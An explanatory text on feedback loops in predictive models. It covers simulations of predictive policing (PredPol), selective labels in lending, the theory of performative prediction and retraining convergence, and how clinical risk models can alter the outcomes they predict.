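Patrols may also prevent crime, an effect that none of the models above includes. In the Los Angeles trial, an average amount of patrolling reduced crime by an estimated 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two differed. If patrols prevent crime, they create a balancing loop, because a patrolled area produces fewer reports and the software later sends fewer officers there. Patrols both prevent drug crime and reveal it, so whether the loop is balancing or reinforcing depends on which effect is stronger.

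### A simulation of Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) examines whether PredPol's algorithm is worse than hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many recent crimes. The study simulated 300 days of patrols with real crime records from Baltimore and compared PredPol with two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crimes and the other on about a year.

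Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance and three had 87.5%. The detected crimes went into the next day's data. Semsar and colleagues repeated this in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents also reported crimes.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest difference between the average police presence in Black and White neighbourhoods. But PredPol's distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer map. By the last day, the longer map detected the most crime in six settings. A comparison over a few weeks could therefore favour the system that does worse later.

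The group that the loop worked against also varied. When PredPol used only records of aggravated assault, it shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. In Baltimore, the loop could enlarge differences between neighbourhoods, and those differences varied by type of crime. The shift could pause or reverse for a while when residents' reports drew officers to a new area.

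Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. Their simulation therefore can't show the kind of bias that Lum and Isaac found by comparing police records with a health survey. Semsar and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá, in which software that used only victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Patrols did not affect those reports, so the bias arose without a feedback loop, and discounting crimes discovered by patrols would not remove it.

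### What became of PredPol

There is little evidence from ordinary use of the software. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021. Neighbourhoods where the software suggested few patrols tended to be Whiter and better off, and many went years without a single prediction. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could differences in crime or in how often victims report it.

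To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know where officers went. Reporters for The Markup asked 38 police departments for patrol data, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than one day's worth. According to their article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Plainfield's officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The feedback loop never closed in Plainfield because officers ignored the predictions.

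Of the predictions whose locations officers did not visit, fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the shift. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most predictions were bound to be wrong.

The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020 and that their chief cited its cost during the pandemic. The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2023 The Markup reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year and that its customers were moving to SoundThinking. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. These events don't show whether a feedback loop affected real patrols.

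### How far does this apply to lending and hiring?

Ensign and colleagues mention lending, hiring and parole as other cases with selective labels, but they model only policing. The runaway feedback in their urn model does not apply directly to those other cases.

The urn model counts discovered crimes without dividing by the number of visits. A bank normally divides defaults by loans. If one group receives 1,000 loans and defaults on 50, and another receives 100 and defaults on five, the bank estimates a default rate of 5% for both, so lending more to the first group doesn't make it look safer. The police could likewise divide discoveries by visits, which would remove the runaway feedback for the same reason that Ensign and colleagues' correction does.

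A mistaken refusal produces no evidence that it was wrong. Suppose a bank makes ten trial loans to a group and continues only if at least 85% of the borrowers repay. Even if the group's true repayment rate is 90%, two or more of the ten will default 26% of the time. The bank then stops lending to the group, so its estimate of 80% or less never changes. By contrast, if the true rate is 80% but the first ten borrowers all repay, the bank keeps lending and later defaults reveal the error.

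Selective labels can also make a group look too safe if the people who made the earlier decisions used information that the model doesn't have. Imagine 100 applicants with the same low credit score. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 20 with the steadiest jobs, of whom 95% repay. Only 60% of the other 80 would have repaid. If the data contains the score but nothing from the interviews, a model will learn that applicants with this score repay 95% of the time. If the bank then replaces the loan officer with the model and approves all 100, only 67% will repay, and the bank will discover the mistake only after making the loans.

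A bank may be able to learn about applicants it refused, for example if a credit bureau shows how one of them repaid another lender. That evidence is imperfect, because the other loan may have had a different interest rate and the other lender also chose whom to accept. A bank could also approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept the extra defaults in order to learn who repays. An employer has fewer opportunities to learn, since it fills fewer positions and seldom hears how a rejected candidate performed elsewhere. If it wrongly rejects everyone without a degree, its records will contain no successful employees without one.

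## When does repeated retraining settle, and on what?

In the policing and lending examples, a model's decisions determined which outcomes entered the next data set. A model can also change the outcomes themselves, or the features that people present to it. If developers respond by retraining, the new model changes the data again. The predictions may settle after a few rounds, swing back and forth, or keep growing.

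Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name and standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if deploying the model that makes it changes the data the model is meant to predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a sentence such as "I promise" is performative because saying it performs an act.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

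Suppose a website publishes the number of people it expects at a bar each evening. Without a forecast, ten people would come on average. Some people change their plans when they read the forecast, so the average becomes

10 + eθ

where θ is the published prediction and *e* is the average number of extra visitors for each additional person predicted. If people like a lively bar, *e* is positive, and if they avoid crowds, it is negative. Every month the website retrains its model, which here just means setting θ to the average of the latest month:

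θ(t+1) = 10 + e·θ(t)

The first prediction is 10, the average from before the website published anything.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 |
| e = −0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| e = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 99.3 |

With *e* = 0.5 the predictions settle at 20, because a forecast of 20 brings 20 people on average. With *e* = −0.8 they alternate between too high and too low, but the swings shrink and the predictions approach 5.6. With *e* = 1.2 the predictions keep rising, because each forecast turns out too low, and when the website raises it, even more people come.

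Unless *e* is exactly 1, retraining leaves only one prediction unchanged, 10/(1 − *e*). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that prediction by *e*, so the process settles only if *e* is between −1 and 1. If *e* is 0.5, the distance falls below 1% of its initial value after seven retrainings. If *e* is −0.8, this takes 21 retrainings, or almost two years for a website that retrains monthly.

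Retraining can settle on an accurate forecast that doesn't reflect how popular the bar would be without it. The forecast of 20 is accurate, but it is twice the number who would have come otherwise. Even the runaway case can settle on an accurate forecast. If the bar holds 100 people, the predictions for *e* = 1.2 reach 100 in the seventh month and stay there, and the bar is full every night.

### The convergence condition

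Real models have many parameters and predict more than one number, so Perdomo and colleagues use more general definitions. In these, θ stands for all of a model's parameters, *z* for a data point (features and outcome together), and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, the penalty for the model's error on that point.

- The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ.
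- The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data responds. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance *d*, the resulting distributions differ by at most εd.
- Repeated risk minimisation means choosing, in each round, the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining it gives the same model back.
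- A model is performatively optimal if its average loss on its own data is at least as low as any other model's average loss on that other model's own data.

The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of earth, this is the least average distance the earth must be moved to turn one heap into the other. If a forecast changes the average attendance at the bar but not the spread, raising the forecast by 1 shifts the whole heap by *e*, so the sensitivity is the absolute value of *e*.

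The main theorem says that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ / β

Here γ is the loss's strong convexity, a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data move by one unit.

To see why the condition works, take two models whose parameters differ by 1. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Retraining chooses the θ where this slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least γ for each unit that θ moves, the two retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so they all converge to the same model.

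For the bar, let the loss be the squared error, (θ − y)², where y is the number of visitors. Its slope in θ is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of θ or y. So γ and β are both 2, their ratio is 1, and the theorem gives the same limit as the table.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit cannot be loosened in general, because for any γ and β, retraining never settles in some cases at or above it. But a particular system may settle anyway, as the full bar did. They also simulated a bank, starting from 18,357 real credit records. Each applicant shifted three features, such as the number of open credit lines, in whatever direction lowered the predicted chance of default. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and did not settle when it was large. The theorem guaranteed settling only at ε = 0.01. When the bank took one small step towards a better model each round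 instead of retraining fully, the corresponding guarantee never applied, but the model settled at small values of ε.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

Weak feedback alone isn't enough to make repeated retraining settle. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1 and the outcome *y* is εθ. For a given outcome, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If the outcome is even slightly positive, retraining moves θ to −1. The next outcome is then negative, and retraining moves θ back to 1. This alternation continues forever, however small ε is, because the loss has no curvature to stop a small change in the outcome from moving the minimum to the other end of the range.

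Sudden jumps in people's response can also keep retraining from settling. Suppose the website publishes the chance that the bar will be crowded. Everyone stays at home if the forecast is 50% or more, and everyone comes if it is lower. No forecast is stable, and forecasts based only on the latest evening alternate between 0% and 100%.

Outcomes are likely to jump when people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier work on Wisconsin public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumped at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help. They treat this as a case that the original theorem can't cover. That is clearly right for a single student, but a large population may still respond gradually. If students' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across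 the cut-off.

The theorem also assumes that the data depends only on the model in use, and that people have finished reacting before developers retrain. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a bank's model. Researchers can model a slow response by assuming that a fraction of the population keeps its old behaviour each round.

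If half of the bar's customers react to the new forecast each month, retraining multiplies the error by 0.5 + 0.5*e* instead of *e*. For *e* = −0.8 this is 0.1, so the predictions run 10, 6, 5.6 and have nearly settled by the third month. A slow response damps the oscillation, much as moving the website's forecast only part of the way each time would. With *e* = 0.5, the factor rises to 0.75 and settling takes longer. With *e* = 1.2, it is 1.1, so the predictions still diverge.

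Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls these changes exogenous shifts and gives the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whatever model the hospital uses. The model that retraining would settle on then changes too, and developers can't assume that a change in the data is a response to their latest model.

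### A stable model can be a worse one

So far the forecast has affected only the average attendance. Suppose it also makes attendance less regular, because people who come for the atmosphere arrive in groups. Let the variance be 10 + 2θ, so that it rises by 2 for each additional person predicted, and keep *e* at 0.5. The average squared error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the true average, plus the variance:

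(10 + 0.5θ − θ)² + 10 + 2θ

| Published prediction | Average attendance | Squared gap | Variance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| 16 | 18 | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Retraining still settles at 20, but a forecast of 16 has the lowest average loss. The stable forecast does no better than a forecast of 12, which is wrong by four people on average.

Retraining can't settle on 16 because it compares forecasts on data already collected. If the website published 16, it would record an average of 18 visitors, and on that data a forecast of 18 has a lower loss than 16. The next retraining would give 19, and later ones would move closer to 20. None of these steps accounts for a higher forecast making next month's attendance more variable.

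Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are close together if the sensitivity ε is low, the loss is strongly convex with parameter γ, and a small change in the data can't change the loss much. The distance between the models is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

"Optimal" here means only that the loss is low. A forecast of 16 scores well because it keeps some people at home, and quieter evenings are easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a higher prediction instead makes the predicted behaviour more likely. People come in two equally common types. A person of the first type acts a certain way with probability ½ + μ + εθ, while the model predicts ½ + θ. For the second type the signs are reversed. With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly predicts 75% for the first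 type. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83% when the true chance is only 77%. Its predictions are exaggerated, but they make people's behaviour more predictable, which lowers the average loss from 0.188 to 0.183.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is also much harder to check than stability. Developers can test whether a model is stable by deploying it, retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To test whether it is optimal, they would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. The survey describes a method by Lin and Zrnic that estimates this from a few deployments. For example, the website could publish 10 for one month and 20 for another, observe averages of 15 and 20 and variances of 30 and 50, draw straight lines through these points and calculate that 16 is best. If attendance doesn't follow straight lines, the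 calculation can be wrong between those points and even more wrong beyond them.

### Choosing at random among old models

Farina and Perdomo remove the limit on sensitivity by changing what counts as a solution. They use online learning, in which an algorithm updates its model after each observation. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the one fixed model that would have done best on the same observations. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per observation shrinks towards zero, whatever data it receives.

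Their theorem concerns a mixture that picks one of the algorithm's past models at random each time it makes a prediction. After *T* rounds, no fixed model can beat the mixture, on the data that the mixture itself produces, by more than

regret / T

on average. This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps. The proof relies on the fact that regret guarantees already allow for data chosen in response to the current model. A population that reacts to each forecast is just one source of such data.

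In the crowded-bar example, a suitable algorithm retrains on all past evenings instead of only the latest. If the first forecast is 0%, everyone comes, and the following forecasts are 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. The forecasts approach 50% instead of jumping between extremes. The bar is crowded on about half of the recorded evenings, so no other fixed forecast would have done much better on those records. Yet a forecast close to 50% gives almost no information about whether the bar will be full or empty that evening.

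The theorem requires a bounded loss, and the known algorithms that achieve low regret efficiently need further conditions, such as a convex loss and a limited range of parameters. For general convex losses, the bound for gradient descent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so tightening it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. The random choice also matters because a single stable model sometimes does not exist, and Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one can be computationally intractable when feedback is strong. But a bank that chose at random among its old models might give the same applicant different scores.

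### What survives strong feedback?

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) keeps to a single model and assumes instead that part of the outcome, which Hardt calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. In the bar example, the stable signal is the ten people who would come anyway. Hardt's basic equation is the same as the website's retraining rule.

The remedy for strong feedback is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to keep a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of δθ² added to the squared error, the rule becomes

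θ(t+1) = (10 + e·θ(t)) / (1 + δ)

and it settles whenever *e* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With *e* = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecast no longer runs away but settles at 33.3. It is badly wrong, however, because a forecast of 33.3 brings 50 people.

Hardt claims that retraining preserves the relative sizes of the stable signals but not their absolute values. A second bar with 20 regulars and the same *e* would settle at 66.7, so the website would rank the two bars correctly. That is enough for a platform that only needs to choose which items to show first. In a version of the method for such platforms, developers rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each round, and the predictions converge to the right proportions however strong the positive feedback is. Hardt's example is a platform where 90% of a click depends on how prominently the model displays an item and 10% on the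 item's quality. At the theorem's rate, the remaining error would shrink by about 10% per round, so it would take 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

The ranking can be wrong if people respond more strongly to some predictions than to others. Suppose the second bar has 15 regulars but its *e* is only 0.5. With the same penalty, its forecast settles at 15, below the first bar's 33.3, although more people would go to the second bar without any forecasts. Hardt allows for such differences and acknowledges that the final predictions may then no longer be proportional to the stable signal.

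When *e* and the number of regulars are constant, two retrainings are enough to measure the feedback. The forecasts 10, 22 and 36.4 rise by 12 and then by 14.4, and dividing the second rise by the first gives *e* = 1.2. With *e* = 0.5, the website could calculate the stable forecast of 20 from its first three predictions and skip the remaining rounds. Random variation in attendance would make the estimate less exact, and if the response changes over time, the ratio no longer measures *e* alone.

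Hardt's main results also assume that the average response follows a straight line, although some curved responses work with a suitable loss. They assume that the data is unlimited and that every kind of case keeps appearing in it. A bank that stops lending to one kind of applicant breaks the last assumption.

### When the bank sees only accepted applicants

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the stable model as the range of parameters allows. The proof doesn't need performative effects. In one example, all applicants repay, but nine-tenths belong to group A and one-tenth to group B. The model has a single parameter, which can be zero or positive. At zero it treats both groups alike, and increasing it improves group B's scores and worsens group A's.

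With full data, the best parameter value is zero, since any higher value scores the larger group too low. But once the parameter is above zero, the bank rejects everyone in group A. It then sees outcomes only from group B, whose members all repay, so each retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum. This case is extreme because the model has only one parameter. A more flexible model could give both groups high scores, but it would still have no outcomes from group A to learn from.

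Valdrighi and colleagues propose using a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants. If accepted applicants with similar features repay 60% of the time, the range for a rejected applicant might be 50% to 70%. Its width depends on how quickly repayment rates can change from one kind of applicant to the next. The bank then chooses the model that performs best under approximately worst-case assumptions within these ranges. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable one if Perdomo and colleagues' original conditions hold, but they don't prove that the model settles.

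In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round, the average width of the ranges fell to about 8 percentage points over 400 rounds. The method came closer to the stable model than retraining on accepted applicants alone did. However, the researchers supplied a figure for how quickly repayment rates could change, which a bank that accepts everyone above a fixed score can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated this figure from a small group of applicants the simulated bank accepted at random.

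### Has anyone checked the assumptions?

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Most experiments start with a real but fixed data set and add a reaction that the researchers choose, as in Perdomo and colleagues' simulated bank. Such experiments can show that the mathematics works, but not that people really react that way.

A few studies use real data on cases where a prediction changes only the outcome, not the features, such as when a prediction leads a school to help a student graduate. According to the survey, these studies weren't mainly about performative prediction, and their data isn't public.

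Measuring a full distribution map would mean deploying many models and waiting each time for people to adjust. In lending, this could take years, and some applicants would receive decisions from models that the bank expected to perform poorly. The results might also become useless if developers changed the model's design, because the map describes how the data changes with a particular set of parameters.

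*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by assuming that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic, because people seldom know a model's parameters, and two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions. But researchers would still have to measure how strongly people respond to the predictions.

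An experiment could also disprove the condition on sensitivity more easily than confirm it. Sensitivity is an upper limit over all possible pairs of models, and deploying two models tests only one pair. The condition is false if their data differ by more than the theorem allows, but a smaller difference doesn't confirm it, because another pair might still differ by too much.

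## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, so a score can change the outcome it predicts. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if acting on it makes that outcome more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give an example of each. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If developers later retrain the model on these outcomes, the readmission example becomes a balancing loop and the death example a reinforcing one.

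### A warning that works

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and raises an alert for 200 of them. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 60 of the 80 cases of deterioration that would otherwise have occurred among them.

| Group | Patients | Would deteriorate untreated | Deteriorate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| No alert | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.5%) |

Without treatment, patients with an alert are 16 times as likely to deteriorate as patients without one, but in the records they are only four times as likely because treatment prevented some of them from deteriorating. If the records don't show who received treatment, a model retrained on them will learn the smaller difference.

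If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the retrained model's estimate of 10% no longer triggers an alert, so the next 80 cases go untreated and the records show 40% again. Another retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats without ever reaching a stable estimate, as in the crowded bar example.

The original model also looks worse than it did, although nobody has changed it. It would have flagged 80 of the 100 patients who deteriorated without treatment, but it flags only 20 of the 40 who deteriorate now. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with septic shock. A model forecasts low blood pressure within six hours, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall. The forecast then counts as a false alarm. The models that prompt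 the most effective treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy, which could lead a hospital to abandon them.

### When doctors withhold care

Balcarcel and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prediction involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. For patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, a model predicts 9%. The hospital refuses them ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Better ECMO machines might since have raised these patients' chances well above 10%, but the hospital would have no data showing this.

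Hospital records can't show whether a patient who was denied treatment would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. An example of the second kind is a prediction that leads doctors to withhold ECMO from a patient who would have died on it too. In both cases, the hospital records a low score followed by a death. Unlike a bank's refused applicants, these patients all have a recorded outcome, so the data looks complete.

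*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Either approach leaves less data to learn from, and patients treated against the prediction are probably unusual, since their doctors had some reason to treat them.

### How an accurate model can do harm

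The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from end-stage cancer to show that the AUC can rise after deployment while patients do worse.

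A medical centre has been giving all these patients radiotherapy to relieve symptoms, and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they survive longest. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the number who survive six months might be:

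| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 55 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

Before the change, 60 patients in one group and 40 in the other survive. Afterwards, 60 and 20 survive, so 20 more patients die under the new policy. But the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which makes tumour growth a better predictor of survival.

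The general result applies to two groups of patients in fixed proportions, where the previous policy was to treat either everyone or no one. The model then changes the care of only one group, and the AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other's. A rise therefore suggests that outcomes got worse if the change affected the patients with the worse prognosis, and that they improved if it affected those with the better prognosis. In the example with 200 alerts, successfully treating the patients with the worse prognosis lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.66.

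Calibration, another common check, has a similar problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. If doctors began treating the patients with a predicted risk of 40% and 40% of them still deteriorated, the treatment would have made no difference to their risk.

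Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so they can't judge a model by the change in its AUC alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their rule only for checking afterwards whether a model used without proper testing did harm. In their numerical experiments, harmful cases occurred even without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### Two simulations of retraining in intensive care

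The studies above concern a single deployment. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated retraining with data from 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulated doctor had a set probability of following the prediction. If the doctor followed it, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death, to represent a switch from treatment to palliative care.

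The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would survive. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and doctors follow every prediction, the false ones cause another 180 deaths. The next training set contains 280 deaths instead of 100. When doctors always followed the model, the false positive rate kept rising over dozens of updates while the AUC stayed stable. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't fall if the model raises everyone's predicted risk but keeps their ranking the same.

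In a test that kept the data in chronological order, a model retrained every year on correct records did better than one last updated in 1997, but it did worse once the feedback loop was switched on. Retraining only on the past year's data, which earlier research had recommended for adapting to a new record system, was among the worst methods. False positives rose more slowly when retraining kept all the older data, or when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

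The most effective remedy was to leave out of the new training data every patient whose death the model had predicted. It worked nearly as well as removing only the falsified records, a step that is possible only in a simulation. But leaving these patients out also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so its success may partly reflect something peculiar to this data. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and it assumes that every false prediction a doctor follows ends in death.

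Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, assumed that acting on a correct prediction can prevent the outcome. They used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston and set the alert threshold so that the model detected 90% of cases. A single retraining reduced a mortality model's specificity, the share of survivors who correctly receive no alert, by 9% to 39%.

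Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that when doctors prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, one retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so 73 of every 100 survivors triggered a false alarm instead of 56. This probably overstates the usual effect, because 0.44 was unusually low. Over all the retrainings, specificity averaged 0.60 without intervention, 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented half.

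Preventing deaths can cause more false alarms because the remaining deaths are harder to predict. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the hospital wants alerts for 90% of those who deteriorate, and the model can't tell patients within the same group apart. Before treatment, it must alert for all 200 high-risk patients and half of the other 800, or 600 in total. In the records made after treatment, 20 of the 40 cases are among the 800. To detect 90% of the cases, or 36, the model must alert for all 200 high-risk patients and 640 of the others, or 840 in total.

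One model can also change the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained a separate model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When the first model's alerts were effective half the time, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the data, and the second model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. This is a hidden feedback loop, because the developers of the mortality model might not know that the kidney model exists.

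When both models were in use, acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. Vaid and colleagues counted a prediction as invalid if doctors had already changed the patient's treatment because of another model. Of 23,053 mortality predictions, 141 became invalid when doctors acted on 10% of correct alerts, and 6,962 when they acted on 75%. Some of these predictions would still have been right, since not every treatment changes a patient's risk of death. The suggested remedy is to issue new predictions after each change in treatment, but this often requires new measurements.

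### Recording who received treatment

The simulations suggest that hospitals should record whether doctors acted on each prediction. Few hospitals can work this out later, because a drug order doesn't show whether the doctor would have given the drug without the alert. Vaid and colleagues recommend that the software delivering a prediction also record the doctor's response, and that hospitals stop using models until they have such software.

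Recording whether doctors acted on a prediction isn't enough by itself. In the simulation, a retrained model given this record as an extra input relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. Leaving patients treated because of a prediction out of the training data removed many of those most like the patients the model needs to detect. At high rates of effective treatment, neither method noticeably restored the accuracy of the mortality model trained after the kidney model.

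### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

A more fundamental solution is to predict what would happen under each treatment. Let r₀ be a patient's risk without treatment, r₁ the risk with it, and *q* the share of similar patients whom doctors treat. If doctors choose those patients at random, the risk in the records is

r = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

An ordinary model learns *r*, the observed risk, which depends on *q*, the share of patients who receive the intervention. For the 200 patients with alerts, the risk is 40% without the intervention (r₀) and 10% with it (r₁). Deploying the model raised *q* from 0 to 1, so *r* fell from 40% to 10% although r₀ and r₁ had not changed. A model that estimates r₀ and r₁ separately doesn't have this problem. Balcarcel and colleagues call this method prediction under intervention.

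It also gives doctors more useful information. In the radiotherapy example, an ordinary model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live longest. Separate predictions show that radiotherapy raises survival by 5 percentage points for these patients and by 20 for patients with fast-growing tumours, which leads to the opposite decision.

Estimating the two risks is difficult because doctors don't choose which patients to treat at random. Suppose 100 of the 200 patients with alerts look unwell, and 60 of these would deteriorate without treatment. The other 100 look well, and 20 of these would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. Six of the ten untreated patients who look unwell deteriorate, as do eight of the 40 who look well. The observed risk among untreated patients is therefore 14 in 50, or 28%, although 40% of all 200 patients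 would deteriorate without treatment.

A standard correction is inverse probability weighting, which could also adjust crime data for patrols. Only one in ten patients who look unwell went untreated, so each of those untreated patients counts as ten. Each untreated patient who looks well counts as 2.5. The 6 cases in the first group and the 8 in the second then give an estimate of 6 × 10 + 8 × 2.5 = 80 cases among 200 patients, which is the correct 40%.

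This works only if the hospital recorded who looked unwell. If doctors relied on an unrecorded impression, the correction can't account for it, and nobody can detect the error from the data. The estimate is also imprecise, because one more or one fewer case among the ten untreated patients who look unwell would change it by five percentage points. And if doctors treat every patient with an alert, or refuse ECMO to every transplant patient, there is no one to give extra weight to. In a randomised trial of the treatment, doctors' choices don't determine who is treated, but the trial must be large to give reliable predictions for many kinds of patients.

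### Evidence from hospitals and randomised trials

Evidence from working hospitals is much harder to interpret than a simulation. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) summarises a test of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. At one large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such a result may mean either that a model is poor or that doctors acted on its alerts and prevented cases.

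Successful treatment alone is unlikely to explain so many missed cases. If the model would have detected 80 of 100 untreated cases, doctors would have to prevent 70 of those 80 for the detection rate to fall to a third. The 2016 change in the definition of sepsis may also have contributed. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one.

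*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a modest fall in AUC for a model that predicts death after surgery. Doctors used the model in some cases and recorded how they responded. But the original data included outpatients, and the new group of patients differed in several ways, so the study can't show whether the doctors' actions contributed to the fall.

Hospitals can measure a model's accuracy without a feedback loop by running it silently, which *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends doing before doctors see any output. A silent trial can reveal a poor model, but it can't show whether patients benefit when doctors use a good one. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment tests this more directly, but other changes in care during the same period can also affect those outcomes.

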